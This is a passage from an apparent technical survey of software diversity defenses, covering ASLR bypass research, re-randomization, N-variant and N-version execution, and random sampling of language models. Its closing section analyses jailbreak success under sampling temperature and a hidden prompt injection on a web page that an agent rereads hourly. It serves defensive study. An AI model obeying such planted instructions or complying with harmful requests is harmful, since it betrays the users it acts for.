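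They also ran a published diversifying tool on 52 Windows libraries and found slightly more gadgets afterward, because rearranging code both destroys and creates gadgets. Homescu's count of surviving gadgets is therefore of little use for assessing this kind of attacker, who doesn't need gadgets found on another copy.

The attack needs an unusually powerful leak that can read almost any address many times, so shuffling still helps against weaker leaks.

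### Learning the key from crashes

An attacker who can't read memory may still learn the key by watching whether a server crashes. Shacham's group had to guess all 16 random bits of an address at once. *Hacking Blind* (Bittau, Belay and colleagues, 2014) showed that an attacker can sometimes guess a stored address one byte at a time. The process crashes unless the guessed byte is right, so each byte takes 128 tries on average. On 64-bit Linux with 28 random bits, the attack needed about 640 tries, compared with about 134 million for guessing the whole address at once.

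They then located gadgets in the same way, without a copy of the program, until they had enough to make the server send its own code over the network. The full attack took about 2,400 requests and one minute against the web server nginx. It also succeeded against MySQL with a vulnerable encryption library, and against a small server that a colleague had written and told them nothing about. Every attack finished within 4,000 requests and 20 minutes. Bittau's group concluded that hiding a program from attackers, or deliberately altering it, may not be an effective defense. This weakens the case for per-user compilation, since the attacker never needed to know which variant the victim was running.

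The attack works only if the flaw is a simple stack overflow that lets the attacker control exactly how many bytes to overwrite. When addresses are random, each replacement process must have the same layout as the one that crashed, and every request must reach the same machine, which a load balancer may prevent. The attack also causes many crashes, so a crash monitor of the kind PaX recommended would have plenty of time to detect it.

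### Side channels in processors and kernels

Programs already running on a machine can find addresses in ways that are harder to detect. For example, a processor keeps recent address translations in a small cache, the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), because looking them up again is slow. A program can time these lookups to infer which addresses the kernel has been using.

In 2025, Maar, Giner and colleagues found in *When Good Kernel Defenses Go Bad* that some kernel defenses make this leak worse. Linux handles most of its own memory in 2-megabyte pages, so a cached translation normally reveals an object's position only to within 2 megabytes. The researchers examined 127 defenses that a Linux security project recommends or that Google uses in its kernel bug bounty program. Three of them make the kernel use 4-kilobyte pages for certain objects, which makes the leak 512 times more precise.

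With any of the three defenses switched on, the attack by Maar's group found the objects in 0.3 to 17.8 seconds. It worked on Intel processors from the 8th to the 14th generation, with almost no errors on an idle machine and about 7 percent false positives on a busy one. The group argues that the leak outweighs the benefit of one of these defenses, which gives kernel stacks their own virtual memory.

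The kernel's own software can also leak addresses. The time Linux takes to search one of its internal tables depends partly on the address of a kernel object, so a program that times many searches can work out that address. *From KernelSnitch to Practical msg_msg/pipe_buffer Heap KASLR Leaks*, a post on Lukas Maar's website, reports tests of this method in nine environments, including laptops, a Raspberry Pi and a Pixel phone, with kernels as recent as 6.18. The method succeeded more than 98 percent of the time on the desktop systems and on Google's bug bounty systems, but needed some adjustment for Android. Memory tagging, a hardware feature that catches invalid memory accesses, does not stop the method because the program makes only valid accesses.

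Both methods require that the attacker can already run a program on the machine, and both only reveal addresses. The attacker still needs a vulnerability to change anything. Project Zero found that real attackers on Android prefer easier methods, so side channels are probably not yet the main way around kernel ASLR there. But side channels limit how well a secret layout can protect against local attackers, since they remain even after developers fix the bugs that print addresses.

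### Code that the processor can run but not read

Snow's tool reads code as data, which ordinary programs rarely need to do. A defender can therefore mark code as execute-only, so that the processor will run it but not read it as data.

This leaves a gap, because a program's data contains many code addresses, such as the return addresses on the stack, that reveal where code is. Readactor, a system from 2015, closes this gap by replacing the code addresses in readable memory with the addresses of trampolines, which are small jumps to the real code, stored in execute-only memory. Because Readactor randomizes the trampolines separately from the functions, knowing where a trampoline is doesn't reveal where its function is.

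Readactor slowed a standard set of benchmarks by an average of 6.4 percent, and its developers used it to protect the whole Chromium browser. However, it has to recompile programs. Older programs sometimes mix data with their code, and making exceptions for these programs leaves some code readable.

Two years later, in *Address-Oblivious Code Reuse* (2017), Rudd, Skowyra and colleagues, including Stephen Crane, the lead author of the Readactor work, defeated Readactor without finding out where any code was. An attacker can call a function without knowing its address if a trampoline jumps there, so they only need to know which trampoline belongs to which function. Rudd's group worked this out by comparing an unprotected copy of the program with the victim's readable data. If the unprotected copy stores the address of a file-opening function in a certain place at a certain moment, the protected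 program will store the matching trampoline's address there.

They built three working exploits this way, two for nginx and one for Apache. The attack is more limited than ordinary code reuse, because the attacker can use only code that trampolines lead to and must find calls whose arguments they can change. It also needs a flaw that lets the attacker read and write the program's data. But it would work even if execute-only memory were perfect, because a program has to be able to read its own pointers. Varying the layout of the data would make the comparison harder, which is a reason to combine the two methods.

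Rudd's group also found that execute-only memory is hard to enforce on Linux. Devices that transfer data directly to and from memory ignore the page permissions, and a special file system can expose a program's memory. If a defender overlooks either route, the attacker can read the code again.

### A new layout after every crash

Bittau's group recommended a simpler defense for servers. When a process crashes, the server should start the program again from scratch instead of copying a process already running. The replacement then gets a new layout, which makes the bytes the attacker has already found useless. In the group's own MySQL test, a script restarted the whole program after each crash, and the attack worked only because that build kept its code at a fixed address instead of using position-independent code.

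Most of the overhead comes from starting the program afresh, because a copied process already has everything loaded. Servers such as nginx are designed around copying processes, so their developers would have to change how the servers create them.

A server can instead keep its layout but delay the restart. With a 30-second delay after each crash, the group's fastest attack on nginx would take about eight hours, so an attacker could still finish overnight on a small site. A delay also lets an attacker keep the server offline, as shutting it down does.

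A defense that reacts to crashes doesn't help if the attacker can guess addresses without causing any. Processors execute some instructions speculatively, before they know whether the program needs them, and discard the results if it doesn't. In *Speculative Probing*, Göktaş, Razavi and colleagues (2020) moved the guessing into this speculative execution. A bad address there doesn't crash the program, so the layout stays the same while the attacker searches it by measuring traces left in the processor's caches.

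### Changing the layout on a clock

The defender can also change the layout without waiting for a crash. This is called continuous re-randomization, and it applies moving-target defense to memory. It makes leaked information go out of date but doesn't prevent leaks.

Whether this works depends on timing. Suppose an attack needs *t* seconds between learning the layout and using it, and the layout changes every *T* seconds. If the leak happens at a random moment, the current layout will last for somewhere between 0 and *T* more seconds, with every value equally likely. The attack succeeds if at least *t* seconds remain, so the chance that the leak is still good is

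max(0, 1 − *t*/*T*)

With *t* = 2, the chance is 80 percent if the layout changes every 10 seconds and zero if it changes every second.

| Layout changes every | Leak still good if the attack needs 2 seconds | Leak still good if the attack needs 0.05 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 seconds | 97% | 99.9% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | 99.5% |
| 5 seconds | 60% | 99% |
| 1 second | 0% | 95% |
| 0.1 seconds | 0% | 50% |

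A defender should aim to reduce the attacker's chance of success to zero, because an attacker who fails can often try again, and a 20 percent chance per attempt means success after five attempts on average. An attacker who can tell when the layout changes can trigger the leak just afterward, and will succeed whenever *T* is greater than *t*.

By the same formula, re-randomizing barely helps against blind guessing. A guess doesn't depend on a leak and the attacker uses it immediately, so *t* is close to zero and the chance is close to 1 for any *T*. Re-randomizing only makes the attacker's list of ruled-out values out of date, and that list gives the attacker an advantage of at most one bit.

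*Methodologies for Quantifying (Re-)randomization Security and Timing under JIT-ROP* (Ahmed, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) estimates a realistic value for *t* by timing its own version of Snow's search on 17 applications, including browsers and web servers. Starting from one leaked address, the search took an average of 4.3 seconds, and at least 2.2 seconds, to find gadgets for every type of operation an attacker might want. Finding a smaller set, based on the gadgets that real attacks use most, took at least 1.5 seconds.

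These times are not very reliable upper limits on a safe *T*. Reading memory took only about 15 percent of the time and searching the contents took the rest, so an attacker with an instant search might need only about 0.4 seconds instead of 2.2. If the attack needs only one address, as with ordinary ASLR, the delay is little more than the time messages take to cross the network.

Changing a running program's layout this often slows it considerably. Snow's group cited an earlier system for a small research-style kernel that became almost 50 percent slower when it re-randomized every second and more than 10 percent slower when it re-randomized every five seconds. By the formula, an attack that needs two seconds would still succeed 60 percent of the time at the five-second interval. Snow's group doubted that re-randomization would be practical for ordinary applications.

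### TASR and Shuffler

TASR was one of two later systems that tried to make rerandomization practical. Bigelow, Hobson and colleagues developed it at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and described it in *Timely Rerandomization for Mitigating Memory Disclosures* (2015). TASR changes the layout when the program produces output instead of at fixed intervals. A remote attacker can only learn an address from something the program sends, so if the code moves each time the program sends output, the address is already wrong when it arrives, however fast the attacker is. The program also doesn't spend time moving code while it has nothing to send.

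This reasoning is weaker for a browser, where the attacker's script can read an address and use it without the browser sending anything. TASR also needs the program's C source code, and MIT News reports that it moves code but leaves the stack and heap in place. An attacker who only wants to change data can still use what they learned about those areas.

Shuffler, from Columbia University and the University of British Columbia, moves all of a program's functions every few milliseconds. It does most of this shuffling in a separate thread, so the program can keep running on another processor core. An attacker is often tens of milliseconds away over the network, so the layout should have changed before their next message arrives. This corresponds to *T* below 0.05 seconds in the second column of the table.

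According to Columbia University's *New Software Continuously Scrambles Code to Foil Cyber Attacks*, the developers still wanted to improve Shuffler's protection against exploits that take advantage of server crashes. The extra thread also burdens a busy server, where another core may not be free.

Neither system has become a standard part of an operating system. Ahmed's group tried to test six re-randomization tools but could get only Shuffler to work. Two were unavailable, two failed to compile or run properly, and policy restrictions kept the group from using TASR. There is therefore much less independent evidence about re-randomization than about ordinary ASLR.

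### Which attacks a moving target affects

In 2011, before either system existed, Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, argued that the benefits are often much smaller than people expect. They compared a key that changes with a key that stays the same, for five kinds of attack:

| Attack | How it gets past the key | Benefit of changing the key |
| --- | --- | --- |
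| Circumvention | Doesn't depend on anything the key varies | None |
| Deputy | Gets the program to apply its own key to the attacker's data | None |
| Brute force and entropy reduction | Guesses, or makes many keys work equally well | At most doubles the attack time |
| Probing | Learns the key from a leak, then attacks | Helps if the key changes very often |
| Incremental | Learns the key piece by piece | Can be large |

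Rudd's attack on Readactor resembles a deputy attack because the program itself follows each trampoline to the right address. Moving the functions behind the trampolines would not affect the attack as long as the trampolines stayed in place.

Bittau's attack is incremental, and this is where Evans and colleagues saw the most promise. Their example is a four-byte key that an attacker can find one byte at a time. Each byte has 256 possible values, so a fixed key takes at most 1,024 probes. If the defender changes the key after every *m* probes, the attacker has to find all four bytes within *m* probes or start again. For *m* up to 256, the chance of doing so is

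*P*(*m*) = C(*m*, 4)/256⁴

where C(*m*, 4) is the number of ways to choose which four of the *m* probes are the correct ones. The attacker needs about *m*/*P*(*m*) probes on average. At 300 probes a second, that gives:

| Key changes after | Average number of probes | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 514 | under 2 seconds |
| 100 probes | 110,000 | 6 minutes |
| 50 probes | 930,000 | 52 minutes |
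| 25 probes | 8.5 million | 8 hours |
| 4 probes | 17 billion | 1.8 years |

Changing the key after every 100 probes makes the attack about 200 times longer, whereas it only doubles the length of a blind-guessing attack, but the attack still takes just six minutes, which is too short. Evans and colleagues considered intervals of 50 or 100 probes ineffective for this reason. They thought that changing the key every 4 to 25 messages would usually add too much overhead, though they had changed the keys for a scrambled instruction set every 100 milliseconds with an average overhead of 14 percent. At 300 probes a second, the key would change every 30 probes and the attack would take about four hours.

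Changing the variant after each crash is better than changing it on a timer if every wrong guess causes a crash. The attacker then has to guess all four bytes correctly in a row, which would take more than five months on average, and the changes add no overhead while the program runs normally. Evans and colleagues warned that a sophisticated attacker might find a way to probe without causing a crash, which speculative probing later did. They suggested changing the variant both after crashes and on a timer.

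Combining defenses can make guessing harder if the attacker can't test them separately. For example, if an attacker must get 24 bits of an address right before testing one byte of an instruction-set key, the two defenses together require guessing 32 bits. But a code-reuse attack injects no instructions, so the attacker doesn't need the key and has to guess only the 24 address bits.

### Changing network addresses, platforms and settings

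Moving-target defense can also change parts of a system unrelated to memory. A defender can give machines new network addresses, move a service between different operating systems or processors, or change passwords and other settings.

Collins's *A Cost-Based Mechanism for Evaluating the Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* describes the network version in terms of assets, which are the machines, and tags, which are labels such as addresses. Lookup services, such as the domain name system that turns website names into addresses, connect the two. When the defender changes the tags, legitimate users look up the new ones, but an attacker who scanned the network yesterday has the old addresses.

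The limits that apply to memory also apply to network addresses. If the number of machines and the range of addresses stay the same, a worm that tries addresses at random finds as many machines after a change as before it. An attacker who is allowed to use the lookup service can find the new address as easily as a customer can. The defense is most useful for machines that only a known group of users should reach. Green, MacFarland and colleagues identified seven properties that such systems need to be effective and assessed four systems against them in *Characterizing Network-Based Moving Target Defenses*.

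Moving a service between platforms can make it less secure. Suppose a defender has four platforms and an attacker has an exploit for one of them. If the defender chooses a platform at random and keeps it, the exploit has a 25 percent chance of working. If the service moves to the next platform every minute, an attacker who keeps trying will succeed within four minutes. With a thousand such services, the attacker compromises about 250 if each stays on its platform and all of them if they move.

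Rotation is worthwhile if the attacker has to stay in control for a long time, because they lose the service again when it moves, but it is harmful if they only need a few seconds to copy a database. *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses*, by Anderson and Mitchell at Sandia National Laboratories, reaches a similar general conclusion. It models a moving-target defense with equations and with a simulation-style network model, and both show that some settings make the protected system less secure. These results come from models, but they are a good reason not to assume that more movement is always better.

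For passwords and access keys, the timing formula applies over days instead of seconds. If thieves take two days to sell and use a stolen key, and keys change every 30 days, 93 percent of stolen keys will still work when used. If keys expire after one day, none will. Changing a secret therefore helps against theft, even though diversity alone does not. Short-lived keys are also practical because software can renew them automatically.

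Most other parts of a system are harder to keep changing. Firewall rules, monitoring tools and fault reports often refer to machines by address, and administrators need to know which platform a service was running on when it failed. If the rules, tools and records aren't updated with every change, the defense will inconvenience administrators more than attackers.

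## Running variants side by side and comparing them

A defender can avoid depending on a secret key by running two or more variants of a program at once on the same machine, giving them the same input and comparing what they do. If the variants differ in the right way, an attack that takes over one makes another crash or behave differently, and the defender can stop the program before the attacker gains anything.

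Giving each machine its own variant makes attacks take more effort, as Coffman and Gearhart (2019) explain in *Diversity as an Enabler for Cyber Resilience*, and limits how many machines an exploit can compromise, but it doesn't protect a machine whose variant matches the exploit. Running variants together on each machine protects each one separately. Even if a million machines all run the same pair of variants, an attack that the pair always detects compromises none of them.

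### Two variants with no address in common

Cox, Evans and colleagues (2006), in *N-Variant Systems*, built a system of this kind at the University of Virginia. A memory address is a binary number, so they made one variant, P0, that uses only addresses beginning with 0, and another, P1, that uses only addresses beginning with 1. The system handles a request as follows:

1. It copies the request to both variants.
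2. Each variant processes the request in its own memory. On an ordinary request they do the same thing, because a sensibly written program doesn't base decisions on the actual addresses.
3. Suppose the request is an exploit that makes the program use an address the attacker has chosen. If the address begins with 0, the exploit may take over P0, but P1 has no memory there and crashes. If it begins with 1, P0 crashes.
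4. A monitor checks the variants whenever they ask the operating system to do something, such as write to a file or send a reply. It allows the action only if both variants ask for the same thing, so a compromised variant whose partner has crashed can't affect anything outside itself.
5. The monitor stops both variants and restarts them from a clean state.

This protection needs no secret, because an attacker who knows both layouts exactly still can't find an address that works in both. A one-bit difference between the layouts is enough, so guessing doesn't help the attacker and more entropy wouldn't strengthen the defense. An attacker can still interrupt the service by setting off the alarm, but Cox's group accepted interruptions as better than a break-in.

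The argument depends on two properties. The first, *normal equivalence*, means that the variants stay in matching states as long as nobody attacks them. If *S* is the state of the original program and *S*₀ and *S*₁ are the states of the variants, then

*C*₀(*S*₀) = *C*₁(*S*₁) = *S*

where *C*₀ and *C*₁ translate each variant's addresses back to the original ones. In this example *C*₀ changes nothing and *C*₁ flips the first bit of every address. The other property, *detection*, means that any input that moves one variant from a matching state into a compromised one must move another variant into a state that the monitor recognizes as wrong.

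Cox's group used the same reasoning against injected code. They put a tag in front of every instruction, 10101010 in one variant and 01010101 in the other. A software layer checked and removed the tag before the instruction ran, so injected code could carry the right tag for only one variant.

### What the comparison misses

The guarantee covers attacks that have to supply a complete address. Several other kinds of attack escape it:

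| Attack | Do the two address ranges expose it? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplies a complete address to read, write or jump to | Yes | The address is valid in only one variant |
| Overflows into a neighboring variable | No | The distance is the same in both variants |
| Replaces only the last part of an existing address | No | The first bit stays correct in each variant |
| Corrupts a number that the program later adds to an address | No | Each variant adds it to a valid address of its own |
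| Arrives when the variants are already in different states | Not reliably | The input may reach the flaw in only one of them |
| Uses a logic error or a stolen password | No | Both variants do what the program tells them to |

On ordinary x86 processors, an overflow can replace only part of an address, because the low-order bytes are stored first and the overflow can stop before it reaches the rest. Some of the AI agents in ExploitGym overwrote parts of addresses to get past ordinary address randomization. Cox's group thought such partial overwrites were mainly a concern on unusual hardware, which now looks too optimistic.

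An attacker could also try to make the variants diverge before the real attack. If an instruction depends on the first bit of an address, an input might leave P0 about to run vulnerable code while P1 is about to run something harmless. The next input could then take over P0 without crashing P1. Timing differences between the variants can create the same opportunity.

Checking only requests to the operating system can also miss a disturbance inside the variants if their outward behavior stays consistent, as *Divergent Multi-Version Execution (DME)* (2026) points out. DME, which uses separate address ranges to detect hardware faults, instead compares the paths the variants take through their instructions. In *Security through Redundant Data Diversity*, Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues extended the N-variant approach to one class of data-corruption attacks, again without relying on secrets.

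### Computing costs and false alarms

Running a program twice takes about twice the computing. Cox's group measured the effect on the Apache web server, using a machine with one processor:

| Setup | Response time under light load | Data served per second under full load |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary Apache | 2.35 milliseconds | 9.70 MB |
| Two variants with separate addresses | 2.77 milliseconds | 5.06 MB |
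| Two variants with instruction tags | 3.02 milliseconds | 3.55 MB |

Running variants at separate addresses made the server only 18 percent slower under light load, because it spends most of its time waiting for the disk and network. Under full load, it cut the server's capacity almost in half. Idle processor cores can hide this loss, but they add to the price of the machine.

If each variant read from the network itself, one would receive the request and the other would find nothing. Cox's group therefore changed the Linux kernel to read the data once and copy it to both variants. The first variant that tries to read the data waits until the other does the same. The kernel also returns the same time and process ID to both variants. It blocks some operations, such as starting another program, because the new program would not come in matching variants. Apache worked without these operations,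 but other servers might not.

Harmless differences between variants can still trigger alarms. In the group's first prototype, the variants ran on separate machines, and a web page that included the time or the machine's network address could look like an attack. The prototype also raised the response time from 0.2 to 2.9 milliseconds. *dMVX* (2020) later reduced the overhead of using separate machines to 3.1 percent on the web server lighttpd, largely by avoiding slow operations over the network.

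Multithreaded programs are harder to compare because their threads may run in a different order in each variant, which changes the order of their system calls. *Multi-Variant Execution of Parallel Programs* (2016) found that this often affects even the security-sensitive calls that a monitor should check most strictly. Ignoring the order would give attackers more freedom, so the system also has to coordinate the threads.

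An alarm that occurs without an attack can still reveal a real bug. Co, Davidson and colleagues (2016) describe two such alarms in *Double Helix and RAVEN*. One came from their own rewriting tool, which made different system requests in each variant, and they decided to exempt the tool from checking. The other looked like a similar mistake, but it came from a previously unknown bug that made the program read and write past the end of a buffer. The ordinary program had shown no sign of the bug on the same input.

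### Testing without secrets

Co's group and a team led by the software company Galois both worked in CFAR, a US military research program. Galois' *Protecting Applications with Automated Software Diversity* describes how a separate evaluation team attacked its variants. The attackers had the source code, knew where the flaws were and could examine every variant. In later rounds they could also read each variant's memory while it ran. The defenses still stopped them from exploiting test flaws that included buffer overflows, code reuse and leaks similar to the Heartbleed bug.

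This is much better evidence than most tests of diversity provide, because the attackers knew more than any real attacker is likely to know. But it covers only memory corruption and comes from the developers. Galois aimed for about 10 percent overhead from monitoring and another 10 percent from the diversity itself, and most of its techniques met that goal on Apache. These figures are for a machine with enough spare processors and memory to run all the variants at full speed. Some programs break the rules of C in ways that diversification would disturb, so Galois lets the defender exempt parts of them, and those parts may be the same in every variant.

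### When two defenses cancel out

If an attack has a chance *P* of succeeding against one randomized variant, and its successes against different variants are independent, its chance of succeeding against *N* variants running together is *P*^*N*. With *P* = 1/65,536, two variants would reduce the chance to about one in 4 billion. But the successes aren't always independent, because the attacker can sometimes design one input that works on all the variants.

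In *Composition Challenges for Automated Software Diversity*, Davis, Larsen and colleagues (2016) found combinations of defenses that are open to attack even though each defense works on its own. Galois' *Automated Software Diversity* explains several of these combinations.

Shuffling the variables on the stack can undo the protection that comes from shuffling the code. If only the code is shuffled, an overflow writes the same false return address in every variant, and that address can't lead to the code the attacker wants in all of them. If the stack variables are shuffled too, the return address sits at a different distance from the buffer in each variant, so a single long input can overwrite each variant's return address with the value that works for that variant.

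Random padding between variables can also help the attacker. An overflow that changes the intended variable in one variant may damage something important in another and trigger the alarm. If the second variant has padding there, the overflow may hit only unused space and do no visible harm.

SafeStack, a protection in the Clang compiler, moves risky variables to a separate stack so that overflows can't reach return addresses. This also makes some overflows harder to detect by comparing variants. On an ordinary stack, an overflow from one function's data into another's has to overwrite a return address, which is hard to replace correctly in every variant. The separate stack has no return addresses between the two functions' data, so the overflow avoids this difficulty.

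A fourth problem comes from scrambling each variable in memory with a different key. An overflow writes the attacker's value with one variable's key, and the program reads it back with another's, so the result is garbage that differs between variants. With 64-bit keys, the chance of producing one particular value is 1 in 2^64. But if the variable records whether a user is an administrator, the program may treat any nonzero value as yes, so almost any garbage works for the attacker. Every variant then makes the same wrong decision. To prevent this, the monitor has to compare the exact values behind the program's decisions as well as the decisions themselves.

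Galois recommends building a set of variants like this:

- Shuffle the code differently in each variant.
- Make sure that no address is valid in all of them.
- Scramble data with different keys, and compare the values used in decisions.
- Give two "twin" variants the same data layout, so that an overflow writes the same value to the same variable in both.
- Add a third variant with the data in reverse order, so that a variable just after the buffer in the twins comes before it in the third.

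Maximum randomization is therefore a poor choice for variants run side by side, although it may suit variants on separate machines. Twins work because the attacker can't give them different values, while their code addresses and data keys require different ones. Cox's group had suggested a similar rule in 2006, that for each kind of attack, two of the variants should differ only in the detail that exposes it. This takes *n* + 1 variants for *n* such details, so covering three kinds of attack would mean running four variants at once.

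### Versions written by separate teams

Variants made by a compiler all contain the original program's logic errors. In N-version programming, separate teams write each version in the hope that they won't all make the same errors. Cox's group describe earlier projects that sent the same requests to Apache on Linux and Microsoft's IIS on Windows and compared the replies. One compared only the status code, so it would have missed a change to the page itself. Others compared more, but had to decide how large a difference was suspicious, because separately written servers rarely behave identically.

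There is also no proof that an attack on one separately written version will fail on another. Cox's group suggested running two Apache variants with separate memory addresses beside one copy of IIS. The Apache pair would reliably expose one class of memory attacks, and IIS might expose some attacks on the application's logic.

Separate versions help less when they share the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether they do, using programs by 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine. Each student wrote a Pascal program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. To be included, a program had to pass 200 random tests, which differed for each program so that the testing wouldn't filter out shared mistakes.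 The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and counted an error in any of a program's 241 outputs as a failure.

If version *i* fails on a share *p*ᵢ of the inputs and the versions fail independently, the chance that none fails on a given input is

*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇)

If *P*₁ is the chance that exactly one version fails, the chance that two or more fail is 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁. At the experiment's failure rates, this predicts about 126 such inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255, including two inputs on which eight versions failed. The versions were individually reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of inputs.

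The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student overlooked a case in which three points lie on a line. In the preliminary analysis, all the shared faults involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them.

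Majority voting still helped. The average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a group of three failed on about 40. Given the failure rates in the paper, a group whose versions failed independently would have failed on only about one.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming at UCLA, and three of his former students objected that the experiment had not used the method properly. They called the programming process casual, the problem too small and the testing inadequate, and said that class assignments were no guide to real systems.

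In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. The students had tested their own programs, and the 200 cases only determined whether a program was accepted into the experiment. UCLA's later study had a 64-page specification, compared with Knight and Leveson's 6 pages, partly because it told programmers which algorithms to use, which left them less room to differ. It also counted identical faults instead of testing whether programs failed on the same inputs. Different faults can cause programs to fail on the same inputs, and these shared failures are what matter when a system compares answers.

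Knight and Leveson made the stronger case. Their critics offered no test showing that versions fail independently, and a NASA-led study of 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, also rejected independence. The objection about scale is fair, but it also applies to UCLA's small student programs. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for their problem and that designers shouldn't assume it elsewhere. The wider question stayed open, and Cai, Lyu (one of the critics) and Vouk still called it debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (2005).

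Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that variants fail independently at the reliability the most critical systems need. For critical aircraft systems, the usual limit is one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

### Versions written by language models

Language models remove the main practical obstacle to N-version programming, the cost of paying several teams. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with five coding tools and 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entrance check, and 27 of those made no mistakes on a million inputs.

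The rest shared mistakes much as the students had. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle containing them. This mistake made versions from different tools and in different languages fail on exactly the same inputs.

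Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits a smaller group of errors about angles, where the text is ambiguous, but the circle mistake looks like a geometry error.

They also found that majority voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which they call strong evidence for the method. Much of that gain comes from outvoting one very bad version, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average single version would have failed about 173 times. Voting can't correct the circle mistake when two of the three versions share it. None of the admitted programs written with OpenAI's Codex tool failed, so choosing a good tool would have worked better than voting.

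Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, reached a similar conclusion with 12 models and 224 programming-contest problems. Among programs that had passed three basic tests, voting in groups of five raised the share of problems solved completely from 88 to 91 percent. They also calculated how much of the gain expected under independence the voting achieved:

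| Five programs written by | Share of the expected gain |
| --- | --- |
| The same model | 24% |
| At least two different models | 44% |

Changing the programming language made less difference than changing the model, and changing the prompt made almost none. The best pair of models reached 97 percent, but its stronger member reached 98 percent alone. Programs that failed on different tests often had the same underlying fault. For one problem, 34 faulty programs showed 16 patterns of failure, but most contained the same reasoning error. The study left out the largest models. The failures of the stronger models it tested overlapped less with those of other models, so newer models may do better.

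*Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) calls a related problem the "popularity trap". Models often converge on the same incorrect program, so a system that picks the most popular answer will pick that one.

These experiments measure accidental errors, but shared mistakes matter more when an attacker is looking for them. In the repeat of the 1986 experiment, inputs that made versions fail together came up by chance about once in 2,300 tests. An attacker who understands the circle mistake can produce such an input at will. If all the running versions share the mistake, they will agree on the wrong answer and the monitor will not detect the error.

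*Galapagos* (2024) uses a language model more cautiously, to rewrite functions of an existing program. A separate tool proves that each new version is equivalent to the original before anyone uses it. Having several versions guards against compiler errors, since the compiler may translate one version wrongly and another correctly. The method can't remove a logic error from the original, because a version without the error would fail the equivalence check.

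## Sampling at random from one language model

Two copies of a language model with the same weights and the same prompt often answer the same request differently, so an attack that works on one copy may fail on the other. This variation requires no extra work from the defender, but it is a much weaker defense than a diversifying compiler provides because it changes individual answers rather than the copies themselves.

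### What temperature changes

In sampling, the probability of each possible next fragment of text depends on a score that the model gives it. The chance of drawing fragment *i* is

*P*(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

where *z*ᵢ is the fragment's score, the sum runs over all fragments, and *T* is the *temperature*, a setting that the operator chooses. At a low temperature, the software nearly always draws a fragment with one of the highest scores. At zero, it simply takes the top one.

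Suppose a model can open its answer to a harmful request only with a refusal or with compliance, and the refusal scores three points higher. The chance of compliance is 0.2 percent at a temperature of 0.5, 4.7 percent at 1 and 18 percent at 2. Raising the temperature makes the less likely opening more common, so if an attacker finds a wording that gives compliance the higher score, a higher temperature makes a refusal more likely.

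### Random answers without a key

Address randomization gives a running program a secret offset that an attacker has to guess or steal. Sampling gives a copy of the model no such secret, because the software normally draws new random numbers for every answer. An attack that uses input *x* therefore has the same chance *p*(*x*) of succeeding against every copy. Its reach is *p*(*x*), and the attacker doesn't need to learn anything about a particular copy.

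Sampling is like using a memory layout that changes after every try. A 2 percent chance of success is then about the same as the chance of guessing between five and six random bits. But when all keys are equally likely, the attacker has no way to choose a better guess, whereas *p*(*x*) depends on how the attacker words the attack. An attacker can test many wordings on their own account and send victims only the best one.

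An operator could create a key by giving each copy a secret *seed*, the number that starts its random number generator, and reusing it for every answer. The copy would then give the same answer to the same input, so a failed attack would fail again if resent. The attacker could still reword the attack, and users who asked for a second answer would get the first one again.

### Two populations with the same failure rate

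Consider two populations of 10,000 copies each. In population A, every copy fails on 2 percent of tries. In population B, 2 percent of copies always fail and the rest never do.

| Tries on each copy | Copies compromised in A (every copy fails 2% of the time) | Copies compromised in B (2% of copies always fail) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 10 | 1,829 | 200 |
| 100 | 8,674 | 200 |

In A, an attacker who tries 100 times on one copy succeeds with probability 1 − 0.98^100, or 87 percent. In B the probability is still 2 percent, because a copy that resists the first try resists all of them. The attacker needs a different attack for the other 98 percent of copies.

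Random sampling produces population A. Programs with separate keys are closer to population B if the keys stay fixed and the attacker keeps sending the same exploit. A defender who tests each copy only once will get the same result from both populations.

The attacker doesn't always have to repeat the attack. If an agent checks the same web page every hour, it reads an instruction hidden there 24 times a day. If the instruction has a 2 percent chance of working each time, it has a 38 percent chance of working at least once in the first day.

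### Randomized defenses before language models

Researchers had the same argument about spam filters and image classifiers. In *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, Yang (2018) proposed randomizing a classifier during both training and use to make it harder for spammers to work out which features to avoid. The method improved robustness on intrusion and spam data.

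An attacker can respond by asking the same question several times. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) simulated an attacker who repeated every probe and discarded those that got inconsistent answers. This raised the attacker's success rate by 16.7 percent.

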